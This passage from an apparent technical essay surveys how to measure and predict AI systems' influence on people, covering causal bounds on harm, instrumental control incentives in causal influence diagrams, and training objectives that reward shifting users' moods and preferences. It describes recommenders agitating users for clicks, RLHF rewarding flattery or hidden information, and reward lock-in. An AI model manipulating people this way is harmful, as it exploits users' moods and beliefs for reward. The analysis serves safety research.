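The first distribution gives the probability of each action agent j could take in its situation s_j, given k's action a_k. The program computes the second by swapping in k's alternative actions, working out j's probabilities after each, and averaging them, weighted by how likely k was to take each action. Over many steps, the average of c is the mutual information between the agents' actions.

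We can apply this formula to the post example by treating a user's mood as the other agent's action. A recommender that shows both posts equally often would receive a reward of 0.18 bits for a political post and 0.20 bits for an apolitical one. The reward would be slightly higher for calming people than for agitating them, but nothing in it distinguishes between the two effects. Showing a post rarely also increases the reward, so a political post that the recommender almost never showed would receive close to 0.84 bits.

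In the experiments, groups with the influence reward eventually collected more apples than standard agents or agents that could only see each other's actions. In one run of Cleanup, the influencing agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movement that there was an apple out of view. When agents could also send each other symbols, those influenced more often tended to earn more from the game (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest).

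Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent's actions may influence another agent in a non-cooperative way. They think messages are safer, because the listener learns only from its own reward and can ignore a message that doesn't help. They add that this may depend on repeated encounters, in which listeners learn to ignore liars. I expect the argument to be weaker for people, who often can't check what they are told and may never find out that a message harmed them. The correlations don't settle the question either, since agents that had trained well for other reasons might both listen better and get more reward.

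Jaques and colleagues describe another attempt to reward influence, a video-game opponent designed by Guckelsberger and others to maximise the mutual information between its own actions and the player's future state. The opponent tended simply to stay near the player.

When both agents are artificial, researchers can store everything the listener knows and rerun the same moment with a different action, which nobody can do with Ana. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with language models that play games against each other. The researchers replay recorded rounds and replace only the partner's latest message, for example with irrelevant text or nothing. Because the rest of the history stays fixed, this isolates the message's immediate effect. A separate experiment changes a model's internal activations and lets the game continue, so effects can build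 up over later rounds.

The same issue arises with people. If researchers check a user's mood only once, five minutes after the user sees a post, a post that agitates the user for ten minutes gets the same score as one that agitates them for a year. None of the measures in the table can correct for this, because the researcher has already chosen when to measure the effect.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) also distinguishes the information in a message from the receiver's use of it. It studies language models that pass each other internal representations instead of words. Mutual information between the message and, for example, whether the sender's answer was correct measures only what the message encodes. To test whether the receiver uses it, the researchers replace the message with one about a different problem, or remove it, and compare the receiver's predictions using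 the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their even mix, so for the two posts it is again 0.19 bits.

### How many people did the post change?

All of these measures compare groups. For individuals, we can sort users into four types according to how they would react to each post. The two models of Ana from the first section then look like this:

| Type of user | First model | Second model |
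|---|---|---|
| Agitated by either post | 20% | 0% |
| Agitated only by the political post | 50% | 70% |
| Agitated only by the apolitical post | 0% | 20% |
| Agitated by neither | 30% | 10% |

The second row is Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that a user is agitated if and only if they see a political post. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a user who saw a political post and became agitated would have stayed calm after an apolitical one. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a user who saw an apolitical post and stayed calm would have become agitated after a political one.

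Let a be the share of users whom either post would agitate. An experiment shows that 70% are agitated after politics, so a + PNS = 0.7. It also shows that 20% are agitated after an apolitical post, and these include everyone in a, so a is between 0 and 0.2. PNS must therefore be between 50% and 70%. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula, where x is the political post, x′ the apolitical one, and y_x means that the user would be agitated under x:

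max[0, P(y_x) − P(y_x′)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y_x), 1 − P(y_x′)]

When posts are assigned at random, dividing 50% and 70% by the 70% of people who are agitated after a political post gives a range of 71% to 100% for PN, the same range we found for Ana. Dividing them instead by the 80% who stay calm after an apolitical post gives 62.5% to 87.5% for PS.

These bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the data. A larger experiment wouldn't narrow them, because each user sees only one post. Ten million more users would make the 70% and 20% estimates more precise but wouldn't show how much the two groups overlap.

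*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves more generally that even unlimited data can't determine what share of people a change harms, except in degenerate cases where at least one of the two versions produces the same outcome for everyone with the same recorded features. In the paper's example, the click rate is 50% on both the old and new versions of a site. As with the undecided voters, the change may have affected nobody or everybody.

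Showing Ana both posts on different days would work only if her background number were the same on both days. Tian and Pearl consider such constancy reasonable for a patient's physical characteristics but less so for economic systems, which outside shocks keep disturbing. Moods seem more like economic systems in this respect.

Medical researchers have a similar debate about what counts as harm. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) separates interventionist harm, where a treatment raises the expected death rate in some recognisable group, from counterfactual harm, where the treatment would kill some individuals. A randomised experiment can establish interventionist harm but often can only bound counterfactual harm.

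### Narrowing the range

The simplest way to narrow the range is to assume that the political post never calms anyone the apolitical post would have agitated. Then a is 20%, PNS is exactly 50% and PN is exactly 5/7. Economists call this assumption "no backlash", and Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, find it plausible for persuasive messages. I find it less convincing for posts and moods, because some people find political news relaxing and apolitical posts, such as holiday photos, irritating.

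Kallus shows that data about the users can also tighten the bounds. Suppose half of users follow the news closely. Of these, 95% are agitated after a political post and 35% after an apolitical one. For the other half, the figures are 45% and 5%, so the overall averages are still 70% and 20%. At most 5% of the news followers could be calmed by political posts, because only 5% are calm after seeing one. The limit is also 5% in the other group, because apolitical posts agitate only 5% of them. PNS is now between 50% and 55%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) also tightens the bounds, using whatever parts of the causal structure researchers know.

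A confounded log can help if we combine it with an experiment. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 without it. The experiment alone shows only that PN is at least 12.5%. Outside the experiment, 1,000 people chose the drug and 2 of them died, while 1,000 avoided it and 28 of them died. At the experiment's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, we would expect 28 deaths among these 2,000 people if none had taken it. The people who avoided the drug already account for all 28. So, leaving aside sampling error, the two users who died would have survived without it, and PN is 100%.

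Platforms usually have both logs and experimental data. Suppose a recommender's log shows that 40 of the 50 users who saw political posts became agitated, as did 15 of the 50 who saw apolitical posts. Suppose also that an experiment implies 20 of the 100 would be agitated if everyone saw apolitical posts. Fifteen of those 20 are in the apolitical group, so the other 5 are in the political group. At least 35 of the 40 agitated users in the political group would therefore have stayed calm if they had seen apolitical posts, which raises the lower bound on PN from 71% to 87.5%. This calculation requires the log and the experiment to describe the same population, which is hard to ensure on a site whose users change from month to month.

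### Persuasion rates

Economists who study persuasion use closely related quantities. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) defines a forward and a backward persuasion rate. The forward rate is the share who took the target action among people who saw a message and would not have acted without it. The backward rate, which equals PN, is the share who would not have acted without the message among people who saw it and acted.

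Their main example is a reform of political education in Chinese high schools. A small average effect there could mean that few students were open to persuasion, or that many were but the new curriculum persuaded few of them. Better targeting might help in the first case, while the curriculum may need to change in the second.

The post example shows how far these measures can diverge. If there is no backlash, the original numbers give a forward rate of 62.5% and a backward rate of 71%. If, in election week, 85% of users are agitated after an apolitical post and 95% after a political one, the average effect drops from 50 points to 10. The forward rate rises slightly to 67% (10/15), because the political post still agitates most of the few users who would otherwise have been calm. The backward rate falls to about 11% (10/95), because nearly everyone who is agitated would have been agitated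 anyway.

The same ratios are still lower bounds without the assumption of no backlash, as long as the average effect isn't negative. Published persuasion rates need some care. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), an earlier paper by the same two economists, found that a commonly used measure does not, in general, estimate the persuasion rate of any population.

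## When does a system gain by changing a person?

A recommender trained only for loading speed and one trained for clicks may both show everyone political posts and leave their users equally agitated. Every measure of the size of their influence would then give the two systems the same score. To tell them apart, we need a model that includes each system's reward, such as the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use.

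### Adding the system to the graph

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It has three kinds of node:

- decision nodes, whose values the system chooses
- utility nodes, whose expected total an optimal system maximises
- structure nodes, which cover everything else in the model

Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision node means that the system observes that variable before it chooses.

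In the post example, the post D is the decision, the user's state O is a structure node and the click U is the utility. Arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U. No arrow runs into D, because this recommender has no information about the user. Everitt and colleagues also draw a fuller diagram, in which the recommender uses a model of the user's original opinions, and those opinions also affect what the user thinks after seeing the posts.

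The diagram shows only which variables affect which. A structural causal influence model adds the functions and background factors of a structural causal model, but the decision has no function until someone supplies a policy.

In the post example, a policy is a probability q of showing the political post. It gets 0.46 + 0.26q clicks on average, so the only optimal policy is to show the political post every time.

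The incentives below depend only on optimal policies. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, an early version of the framework, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) concede that assuming perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent.

### What free control would be worth

Suppose the recommender could set each user's mood directly, as well as choosing the post. It would agitate everyone, show them political posts, and get 0.9 clicks per user. It can get at most 0.72 by choosing posts alone. The difference, 0.18, is the value of control of the user's mood.

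In general, a variable X has positive value of control (Definition 15 in the 2021 paper) if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g],

where π is the policy and g is a new function for X with the same inputs as the old one. The left side is the most the system can earn as things stand. The right side is the most it could earn if it also chose how X responds to its causes.

The idea comes from decision analysis, which quantifies the value of control. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates it with a player who earns 1 for guessing correctly how a fair coin has landed and 0 otherwise. The player can expect to earn 0.5 without control of the coin. A player who controls the coin can set it to heads, guess heads and earn 1, so control is worth 0.5.

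This definition doesn't require the system to be able to affect X. In one of the 2019 paper's examples, a program recommends how many calories someone should eat, based on the step count from their fitness tracker. Better tracker firmware would make the count more accurate and the recommendations more useful, so the firmware has positive value of control, even though the program's recommendations can't change it.

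In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". In 2020, Carey, Everitt and colleagues wrote that this overstated the incentives that shape a system's behaviour. Under the old definition, a chess program has such an incentive on the other player giving up at once, whether or not any of its moves could bring that about. Similarly, a pilot would have what the 2019 paper called an "observation incentive" for the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. The 2020 paper replaced both concepts with narrower ones, and the 2021 paper kept the old quantities under their traditional names, value of control and value of information.

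Value of control, the older concept, is still useful when the graph may be incomplete, because it shows which missing arrows a system could gain from. The 2019 paper notes that a system can do nothing about a variable its decision doesn't affect, if we take the model literally. But it adds that models are approximations. For example, a particular sequence of button presses can make the game Super Mario World run arbitrary code, so a designer who had drawn no arrow from the controller to the game's program would have been wrong.

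### What the decision gains through one variable

The narrower concept is now called the instrumental control incentive. It compares what an optimal policy earns with what it would earn if X alone responded to a different decision. According to Definition 17, there is an instrumental control incentive on X in a decision context pa (the values the system has observed) if, for all optimal policies π*,

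E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

The left side is a nested counterfactual in which the optimal policy's decision stays in place, but X takes the value X_d that it would have had under decision d.

The printed definition doesn't specify d. The 2020 version requires only that some alternative decision makes a difference. This must be the intended reading, because the two sides are equal if d is the decision the policy makes anyway.

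For the post example, we need the expected clicks for each combination of a post and the mood that a post would produce:

| Post shown | Mood as after a political post | Mood as after an apolitical post |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Apolitical | 0.485 | 0.46 |

The optimal policy shows the political post. The two numbers in that row differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood.

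The difference, 0.30, is the indirect effect of the political post through mood. The direct effect is the change from switching the apolitical post to the political one while holding moods at what the apolitical post would produce, which is 0.42 − 0.46 = −0.04. The two add up to the total effect, 0.72 − 0.46 = 0.26.

Splitting the total in the other order gives a very different result. If we keep the apolitical post and change only the moods, clicks rise from 0.46 to 0.485, an indirect effect of 0.025. The direct effect is then 0.72 − 0.485 = 0.235. The two splits disagree because agitation raises the chance of a click from 0.3 to 0.9 on a political post but only from 0.45 to 0.5 on an apolitical one, so a system gains much more from agitating people if it then shows them political posts.

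Definition 17 holds the optimal decision fixed, so it uses the first split. This makes sense if we want to know how much the system's actual policy depends on changing people. But anyone who reports that a certain share of a recommender's clicks "comes through" users' moods should state which post they held fixed.

### Control already used and control still missing

The value of control is what the system could still gain from more power over a variable, while the indirect effect, which measures the instrumental control incentive, is what it gains from the power it already has. Everitt and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of the value of control. That is right about the graphs, but the indirect effect is not a part of the value of control. Suppose political posts agitated every user. The recommender would then earn 0.9 clicks, the most it could earn even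 with free control of moods, so the value of control would be zero. The indirect effect would be 0.9 − 0.42 = 0.48, larger than before.

Both concepts concern what a system could gain by affecting a variable. A response incentive, by contrast, exists when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in the variable. For example, a recommender that checks whether users are already agitated before it picks a post may have a response incentive on their earlier mood and an instrumental control incentive on their later mood.

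Whether a system gains by changing people can also depend on what it observes. Suppose each user's clicks depend only on mood. Half of users click with a 90% chance when agitated and a 30% chance when calm, and for the other half the figures are reversed. A recommender that can't tell the two groups apart gets an average of 0.60 clicks per user whether it shows a post that agitates people or one that calms them. It gains nothing by changing moods, because the extra clicks from one group are offset by lost clicks from the other.

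Now suppose the system can tell the two groups apart. It shows political posts to the first group, which earns 0.72, and apolitical posts to the second, which earns 0.78. The average rises to 0.75, and the whole increase comes from putting each group in the mood in which it clicks most. The system now has an instrumental control incentive in both contexts, although its objective and its effect on people's moods haven't changed. Personal data can therefore create an incentive to influence people.

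### A test that needs only the arrows

Designers often don't know the numbers in a table like the one above. The main result about instrumental control incentives, Theorem 18, needs only the diagram. It holds for any diagram with a single decision:

*The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X.*

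In the post example, the path from D through O to U passes the test. For the recommender trained on loading speed, an arrow runs from the post to the user's mood, but no path leads from mood to loading speed, so this recommender can't gain by agitating anyone, whatever the numbers are.

The test also works for systems that don't seem designed to persuade. One example from the 2019 paper is a question-answering system that is rewarded when its answers turn out to be correct. If people read its answers and act on them, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. A well-respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy could cause investors to lose confidence, which would make the prediction come true.

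The proof of the theorem has two parts. For the first, suppose there is no path from D through X to a utility. Then either there is no path from D to X, or there is no path from X to a utility.

- If no path runs from D to X, changing the decision doesn't change X. X_d is the value X had anyway, so holding X there has no effect.
- If no path runs from X to any utility node, X may change, but setting it to another value leaves utility as it was.

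In both cases, U_{X_d} equals U for every setting of the background factors, so the two expectations in Definition 17 are equal for every policy, including the optimal ones.

For the second argument, suppose there is such a path. We need to show that at least one model with this diagram contains the incentive. Let D be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals D, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. Now let X respond as if the decision had been 0. X becomes 0, and the variables after it copy the 0. Utility falls from 1 to 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

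Because the theorem is about what a diagram "admits", it is much more informative when there is no path than when there is one. If there is no path, no model with that diagram has the incentive. A path shows only that some model has it, and the model in the proof is an artificial chain of copies that may be quite different from the real system. For example, if agitated and calm users happened to click equally often, the path would still be on the diagram, but the recommender would gain nothing by changing their mood.

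Researchers don't know how often a path comes with a real incentive. Where a causal graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues thought a similar result could probably be proved for incentives, but Carey still listed the question as open in 2024. Even a proof would have limited practical use, because a gain of one click in a billion would count as an incentive.

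Theorem 16 gives a separate graph test for the value of control. We remove the arrows from any observations that can't help the system decide, and X passes if there is still a directed path from it to a utility node. The path can run through the decision, as it does for the fitness tracker's firmware. In the fuller recommender diagram, every variable other than the decision passes, including the user's original opinions, but only the influenced opinions and the clicks pass the test for an instrumental control incentive.

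### What the incentive doesn't tell us

The graph test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The diagram would look the same even if agitation increased the chance of a click by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives. If we know the functions, we can calculate the indirect effect, as we did for the post example, but then we no longer need the graph test.

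Definition 17 also has no direction, because it only requires the two expectations to differ. Suppose calm users click on political posts 90% of the time and agitated users 60% of the time, while the figures for apolitical posts stay the same. The political post now earns

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69,

which still beats 0.46. If we keep that post but give users the moods an apolitical post would have produced, clicks rise to 0.84. The recommender loses 0.15 clicks per user by agitating people, and would earn more if its posts left them calm. The definition still counts this as an instrumental control incentive on mood. To answer the question of whether a system gains by changing a person, we have to check the sign of the indirect effect as well.

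Requiring the condition to hold "for all optimal policies" can hide a gain too. Suppose the recommender could also show an apolitical post that 72% of users click regardless of mood. This post ties with the political one, so some optimal policy gains nothing through mood, and there is no instrumental control incentive. But training might still produce a policy that shows the political post.

The definition also doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation. Suppose the political post in the example were a good maths lesson, the apolitical post were a poor one, "agitated" meant "understands fractions" and a click were a correct answer. The good lesson would then gain 0.30 correct answers by changing what pupils understand, which most parents would welcome. Some instrumental control incentives are essential to a useful product. When Everitt and colleagues redesign their recommender to remove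 the incentive to control opinions, they deliberately keep an incentive to control predicted clicks, so that the system still delivers content people want. Whether a system intends the change is a separate but related question.

The absence of an incentive can also mislead. Carey and colleagues warn that it means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy. Suppose a post changes both a user's opinion about immigration and the pages they follow, and only the pages affect later clicks. The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the opinion because no path to clicks runs through it. But if the same posts always change both, the recommender will shift opinions as reliably as if it had that incentive.

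Carey's thesis adds a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers side effects like this one. It exists when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graph test requires a directed path from the decision to the variable and a directed path from the decision to a utility node, but the variable need not lie on the path to the utility node. The recommender trained on loading speed passes this test for users' moods. Like the measures of size, the impact incentive depends on the choice of baseline and distance.

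### Getting the graph right

All of this depends on having the correct diagram, and data may not be enough to find it. Suppose political posts agitated everyone and apolitical posts agitated nobody. Post and mood would always match, so even an experiment with randomly assigned posts couldn't show whether users clicked because of the post or because of their mood. A diagram with an arrow from mood to clicks would fit the data as well as one without it, but only the diagram with the arrow admits an instrumental control incentive on mood. The 2021 paper makes the same point with two abstract diagrams that have identical probabilities under every policy.

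Everitt and colleagues reply that causal relationships often follow directly from how designers build a system and its objective. This is a good answer for some arrows, since an engineer knows whether clicks count towards the reward. But engineers can't tell from the design whether a post changes someone's opinion, or whether the new opinion changes what they click on, so someone has to study people to find out.

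More troubling, two reasonable diagrams of the same system can lead to opposite answers. Carey shows this with Q-learning, a standard method in which a system learns to predict the reward from each action and then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In a Q-learning version of the post example, a predictor learns from past clicks that political posts earn 0.72 and apolitical posts 0.46, and a selector then shows the post with the higher number.

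If we treat the whole system as the agent and clicks as its utility, a path runs from its decision through the user's mood to its utility. That path disappears if we treat only the selector as the agent and the predicted number as its utility, because the prediction is fixed before the user sees anything. The second diagram therefore has no instrumental control incentive on mood, but the system still shows the same posts and agitates the same people, and 0.30 of the 0.72 clicks in its prediction come from agitation. Carey concludes that harmful influence may still be finely tuned to the system's objective in such cases, and that researchers need to better understand this dependence on modelling choices. Until they do, a finding of "no incentive" is only convincing if the diagram includes the process that trained the system.

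Some situations don't fit a single diagram. A user might mute political content after one bad evening, which removes the arrow from political posts to mood. Everitt and colleagues accept that causal diagrams represent such changing relationships poorly. Decision trees can represent them because they have a separate branch for every course of events, but they grow very quickly. Carey suggests developing similar tests for trees.

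### More than one decision

Definition 17 and Theorem 18 apply to a single decision. That decision can be the choice of an entire policy for a long series of steps, but the analysis then can't show which step gives the system a reason to influence someone.

When a system makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock with the code 9, 9. A player can gain by setting the second digit to 9 if the first is 9, but has no incentive to do so if the first is 8, because no second digit will then open the lock. Similarly, a recommender might profit from angering a user with its tenth post only if the first nine had persuaded them to join a political group.

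Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive, depending on whether it is present:

- under every policy
- under every optimal policy
- under at least one optimal policy
- under at least one policy of any kind

Each version implies the next. At the lock's second digit, the incentive is present under every optimal policy, but not under every policy. For any given decision, we can treat the other decisions as ordinary variables and apply the test for a single decision. If there is no path, all four versions of the incentive are absent at that decision. The more dependable half of Theorem 18 therefore still holds when a system makes many decisions, as a chatbot does when it sends hundreds of messages to the same person.

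Carey's thesis also reports two extensions by other researchers. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues found a complete graph test for which observations a system needs. It covers all diagrams with several decisions in which the system never forgets anything it could still use. The test concerns the information a system responds to, not what it gains by influencing people. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues formalised causal influence models with several agents. These models provide a basis for studying incentives among the agents, but the thesis leaves the full analysis to future work.

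Modelling several agents could add or remove incentives. If we model a person as an agent pursuing their own goals, they have fewer plausible ways to react, which may rule out incentives that the single-agent test allows. But people can also respond to a system's policy, as well as to its individual actions. Suppose users learn that the recommender shows much more politics to anyone who clicks on it. Some will stop clicking on politics before they have seen any posts that day. The policy has changed their behaviour through a path missing from the original diagram, and Carey warns that such paths could create incentives that the single-agent test rules out.

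## When does training reward a system for changing people?

The instrumental control incentive concerns a single decision, while Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for a sequence of decisions. A training objective creates an influence incentive (Definition 7) if every optimal policy influences the person in the sense of Definition 6, meaning that the person's cognitive states evolve differently than they would under the inaction policy.

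The definition leaves out the reason for the change, so a system can have an influence incentive even if its reward doesn't depend on the person.

### Two meanings of "incentive"

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a policy rewarded only for its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. In Bob's setting, the best such policy tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to show him conspiracy theories. If he starts in his natural state, the chance that he is still natural at both of the next two steps is 1/4, compared with 1 if the system did nothing. Every optimal policy influences Bob, so there is an influence incentive. But the reward would be the same whatever happened to Bob, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

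Carroll and colleagues call their definition broader than the earlier ones. It does cover side effects, but it misses some instrumental control incentives. Suppose a system's reward is Bob's own rating at each of two steps. Doing nothing twice earns 10 + 10 = 20, and showing conspiracy theories twice earns −100 + 100 = 0. The two mixed plans earn −90 and −200. The best policy is to do nothing, so there is no influence incentive. But if the system does nothing at the first step and Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist anyway, as he would have after seeing the content, the total is 110 or −90, depending on what the system shows him next. Bob's state affects the reward, so there is an instrumental control incentive on it. The system could get more reward once Bob was a conspiracy theorist, but two steps are too few to make up for the reward it would lose by converting him.

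The main argument for the influence incentive is that it describes what will happen to people if training succeeds. Earlier work often tried to remove only the direct incentives, on the assumption that accidental side effects are usually milder. Carroll and colleagues doubt this assumption, citing a simulated recommender by Farquhar and others in which it fails. A user who ends up believing conspiracy theories is just as badly off even if changing the user's beliefs did not increase the system's reward.

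The argument for the instrumental control incentive is that it helps predict what more training will do. More training makes a random policy's choices more evenly random but doesn't lead it to more effective ways of converting Bob, whereas a system that is rewarded when Bob converts might find them. The instrumental control incentive also doesn't require a "do nothing" action, which many deployed systems lack. Someone auditing a finished system probably needs the influence incentive more, while someone designing a reward needs both.

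### Which version of the person gives the score?

If a person's standards can change, a training objective has to specify whose standards apply at each step. Most training methods never state this, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the way engineers collect feedback settles it. They compare eight objectives. The table shows three of them, each with a practice that it resembles:

| Objective | Total reward | Who scores each step | Similar practice |
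|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | The person as they are at that step | Recommenders that maximise clicks over many steps |
| Final reward | Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | The person as they are at the end | Learning from people's ratings of finished responses |
| Initial reward | Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | The person as they were at the start | Training against a fixed model of what someone wants |

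Real-time reward seems natural because people judge each moment as they live it. Clicks work this way, since they reflect what the user wants at the time.

If Bob starts in his natural state, always showing him conspiracy theories costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later step. Over H steps that makes 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H. At two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. At three steps, conspiracy theories win by 100 to 30, and their lead grows from there. Natural Bob's objection counts only once, because after the first step he has become someone who doesn't object. (One table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which contradicts both the main text and this arithmetic.)

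Carroll and colleagues argue that ratings from different versions of Bob must be on the same scale before a defender of real-time reward can say that many good steps outweigh one bad one. In another of their cases, a person at first rates inaction 5 and some action 0. The action turns them into someone who rates inaction 25 and the action 20, and inaction turns them back. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, but acting twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore acts against the wishes of both versions, because acting makes the person a more generous rater.

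**Final reward** relies on hindsight, which is sensible if people's judgement improves over time, but it gives the system even more to gain from influence. With a single step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory earns 100 while doing nothing earns 10, because the reward depends on how the resulting Bob evaluates the outcome, and natural Bob's objection isn't counted.

Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare finished responses from a language model and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If a response flatters its reader or hides information, the reader judges it after the flattery or omission has had its effect. They treat each token, or fragment of text, as a step that could change the reader, and assume that readers return to the same state before the next response. They admit that this stretches the idea of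 preference change. If a step is a whole response, the same training looks more like myopic reward, which counts only the current step.

**Initial reward** can still favor influencing a person, even though the person's later standards don't count. For example, a company might learn what a user wants, freeze that reward model and train a chatbot to satisfy it over long conversations. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would have returned to his natural state after one step if left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model later may not help, since Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories if he is still a conspiracy theorist.

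Bob's lock-in is a side effect. His initial standards give the content 100 points whether or not he still likes it, so his later preferences don't affect the system's reward. In the cooking game Overcooked, lock-in can be instrumental. Suppose the player starts out caring only about plates, but handling an onion would make them like onions more, so they might deliver fewer plates later. A robot that maximises the player's initial reward can gain by keeping the player away from onions, even when using an onion would have helped the score. The robot's action affects the reward through the player's preferences and later choices, so the graph test of Everitt and colleagues would flag this case.

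Initial reward can also favor changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and would rate each further step −10. But his initial self wanted him to write, so the best policy under initial reward is to keep encouraging him indefinitely. The example can be changed to make the later Derek arbitrarily miserable, and the best policy stays the same.

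The objectives match real training only loosely. The match depends on the system being able to work out a person's cognitive state from what it observes, on people in the same state changing in the same way, and on training covering the situations that arise after release. When these assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes many people's judgements at many moments. Carroll and colleagues expect that optimising this mixture would still reward some unwanted influence, because nothing in ordinary training makes the system balance those judgements correctly. Their expectation is a reason to examine each system, but it isn't evidence of how much influence any system has.

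### How the horizon matters

Researchers had disagreed about whether training a system to look further ahead makes harmful influence more or less likely. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects of looking further ahead.

A longer horizon allows slower kinds of influence, since a system trained on single steps can't learn a strategy that takes ten. It also gives influence more time to make up for the reward lost in exerting it, as with Bob. But it can also reveal drawbacks that a short horizon misses.

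Their Theorem 1 is about the second effect. It covers real-time reward in settings with finitely many states, no randomness and two cognitive states. The person starts in θ₀ and moves to θ_Δ only if the system takes a certain action in a certain reachable state. They can never go back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run from that starting point. Let s′ be the state of the world just after the influencing action, and let Π₀ contain the policies that never change the person. If some policy π and some ε > 0 satisfy

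r̄(π, s′, θ_Δ) − max_{π₀ ∈ Π₀} r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

In words, if the changed person would give more reward per step than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, a sufficiently far-sighted system will change them. The proof constructs a policy that heads for the influencing action, takes it and then follows π. Reaching that action takes a fixed number of steps, so the policy loses only a limited amount of reward on the way. After that, it gains more than ε per step on average over policies in Π₀, which eventually makes up for the loss.

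The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he can return to his natural state, but the arithmetic is similar. Converting him lowers the reward by 110 at the first step (−100 instead of 10) and raises it by 90 at each later step, so two later steps more than make up for the loss.

In the theorem, distant rewards also count in full, but many training methods discount them. If each step's reward counted half as much as the one before, Bob's later gains could never total more than 90, and the system would not change him, however long the horizon.

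Influence can also stop paying as the horizon grows. In another example from the paper, the system must choose at the start whether to influence someone at every step or do nothing at every step. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. The first two influencing actions earn −10 each, and the person changes only after the second. From then on, the influencing action earns 11 − t at step t, counting from 0, so the rewards are 9, 8, 7 and so on, and eventually turn negative. One could imagine an assistant that talks somebody into a hobby they resist, then enjoy, then tire of. Over H steps, for H of at least 2, influence earns

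−20 + Σ_{t=2}^{H−1} (11 − t) = −H²/2 + 23H/2 − 41.

| Horizon | Influence at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 11 | 25 | 11 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

At a horizon of 1, the system can't change the person at all. From 2 to 5 it can, but it earns less reward if it does. Influence is optimal from 6 to 15 and never at longer horizons. (A summary table in the paper has 10 − s in place of 11 − s, where s is the step number. With that reward, influence would be optimal only from 7 to 12.) In another setting constructed in the paper, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one. These examples are contrived, but they show that shorter horizons aren't always safer.

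Clickbait is a more familiar example of influence that increases reward at a horizon of 1. Suppose a trusting user gives 3 points to a news story and 4 to clickbait, but clickbait disillusions them, and they then give 1 point to anything. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by anything scores 5, while news followed by clickbait scores 7, so a system that plans two steps ahead starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan at each step, it never shows the clickbait.

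YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a horizon long enough to capture the harm from clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn that habit-forming recommendations increase its reward. Their example is hypothetical, and it is still unclear how often real recommenders learn such strategies.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user will watch over the rest of the session. It makes one choice at a time, but its prediction depends on the videos that come later. If engineers keep retraining the predictor on the results of its own choices, they are in effect running a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With accurate predictions and users who react consistently, it converges on the best policy for the whole session. Real predictions are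 noisier, so the effective horizon probably falls between one video and the full session.

### Training on simulated approval

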